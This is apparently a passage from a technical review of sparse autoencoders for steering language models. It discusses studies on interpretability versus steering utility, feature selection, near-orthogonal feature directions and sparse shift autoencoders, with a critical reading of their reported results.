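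In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features steer better. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's test of whether a description of a latent predicts when it is active, and steering with the *AxBench* score.

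Kendall's rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering was 0.30, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents and −0.22 among those with about 520, though the negative correlation could be due to chance. By contrast, Jørgensen and Hansen report evidence that steering with interpretable features may not require a very sparse SAE.

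Choosing better features helped more. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of selecting them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's method identifies the tokens that a feature's direction most promotes, amplifies the feature, and checks whether those tokens become more likely. Wang and colleagues' own method amplifies a feature and measures how much the model's confidence in its top token changes, up or down. If that token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, the change is $-\ln 0.8 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.47$.

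| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Favoured tokens become likelier | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Largest changes in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues describe their method as a 52.52 per cent improvement over the older one. That figure is the difference between the two methods' average percentage gains over no selection. The new method's average score in the table is about 30 per cent higher than the older one's. The new method also did worse than the older one in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE type. All the scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

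After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict how well the best features steer. The result is suggestive, but they tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which adds noise to the comparison. They also compared whole SAEs, so a feature that is easy to interpret could still be a better choice for steering than others in the same SAE.

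### Making feature directions nearly orthogonal

If two features write in similar directions, raising one also adds some of the other. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to reduce this overlap. Let $f_j$ be the direction of feature $j$, scaled to length 1, and suppose that later layers read feature $k$ by projecting the activations onto $f_k$. Raising feature $j$ by $\delta$ then changes the reading of feature $k$ by $\delta\, f_j \cdot f_k$. They prove an upper limit on the resulting error in the model's output, and the limit grows with the average over features of

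$$\sum_{k \neq j} (f_j \cdot f_k)^2$$

The overlap can't be made arbitrarily small when there are more features than dimensions. An inequality they quote implies that this sum averages at least $d/m - 1$ for $d$ features in $m$ dimensions. Their SAE has 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, so the average is at least 27.4. Random directions would give about 28.4. An orthogonality penalty can spread out features that cluster more than random directions do, but it can't remove all the interference. In practice, many faint readings may have no effect on the network, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

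Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a TopK SAE with a penalty on the overlaps. They inserted it permanently into the language model and used LoRA to adapt the model to it on mathematics problems. They found 12 features for men's first names and swapped them in 30 word problems, trying every pair of names, which made 3,960 tests. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9 per cent of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2 per cent without one. Accuracy on the problems didn't change significantly.

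The evidence for fewer side effects is less convincing. The share of the original answer's wording that survived a swap rose only from 0.763 to 0.773, and with the two weaker penalties it fell to 0.746 and 0.730. The test is also easy to pass, because changing a character's name doesn't affect the arithmetic. A swap of tense or sentiment would be more likely to affect related concepts.

Mueller and colleagues tested features that already had additive effects but still changed several concepts. They suggest that training features to be orthogonal may not make them independent. Two orthogonal directions can each affect both tense and sentiment if the model's later layers use each direction for both.

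### Learning from differences between texts

A sparse shift autoencoder takes a different approach, which comes from causal representation learning. It takes the difference $\Delta z$ between the activations for two texts, and rebuilds it from as few changed concepts as possible:

$$\min_{r,\,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\Delta z - q(r(\Delta z))\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\|r(\Delta z)\big\|_1 \le \beta$$

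Here the encoder $r$ and the decoder $q$ are both linear apart from an offset, and $\beta$ limits the average size of the changes. As with other paired data, favouring codes that change little helps rule out features that mix concepts. Under the method's assumptions, the features match the concepts up to reordering and rescaling.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains why steering requires this strong form of identifiability. Recovery up to affine maps is enough for linear probes but not here. Suppose the activations are $z = Ac$, where $c$ lists the concepts, but the learned directions are the columns of $AL$ for some invertible matrix $L$. Adding the $k$th learned direction gives

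$$z + ALe_k = A\,(c + Le_k)$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The push therefore changes every concept with a nonzero entry in the $k$th column of $L$. Researchers could undo the mixing afterwards by learning the inverse of $L$, but for that they would need, for every concept, pairs of texts that differ in that concept alone.

In Mueller and colleagues' tests, the guarantee didn't lead to selective steering. Sparse shift autoencoders had mean selectivities of 0.29 to 0.50, lower than those of TopK SAEs in all four comparisons, though some of their individual features were among the best in the study. Later layers can't be the cause, because both the steering and the probes were at the final layer, so it must be the learned directions, the probes or both.

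Part of the problem may be that Mueller and colleagues paired the training sentences at random. If all the values of a concept are equally common, two random sentences differ in voice half the time, in tense half the time, in sentiment two thirds of the time and in domain three quarters of the time. On average they differ in about 2.4 of the four concepts, and in most of their words, so the shifts were not very sparse. The grammar could just as easily generate pairs that differ in only one or two concepts, which would test the method more fairly.
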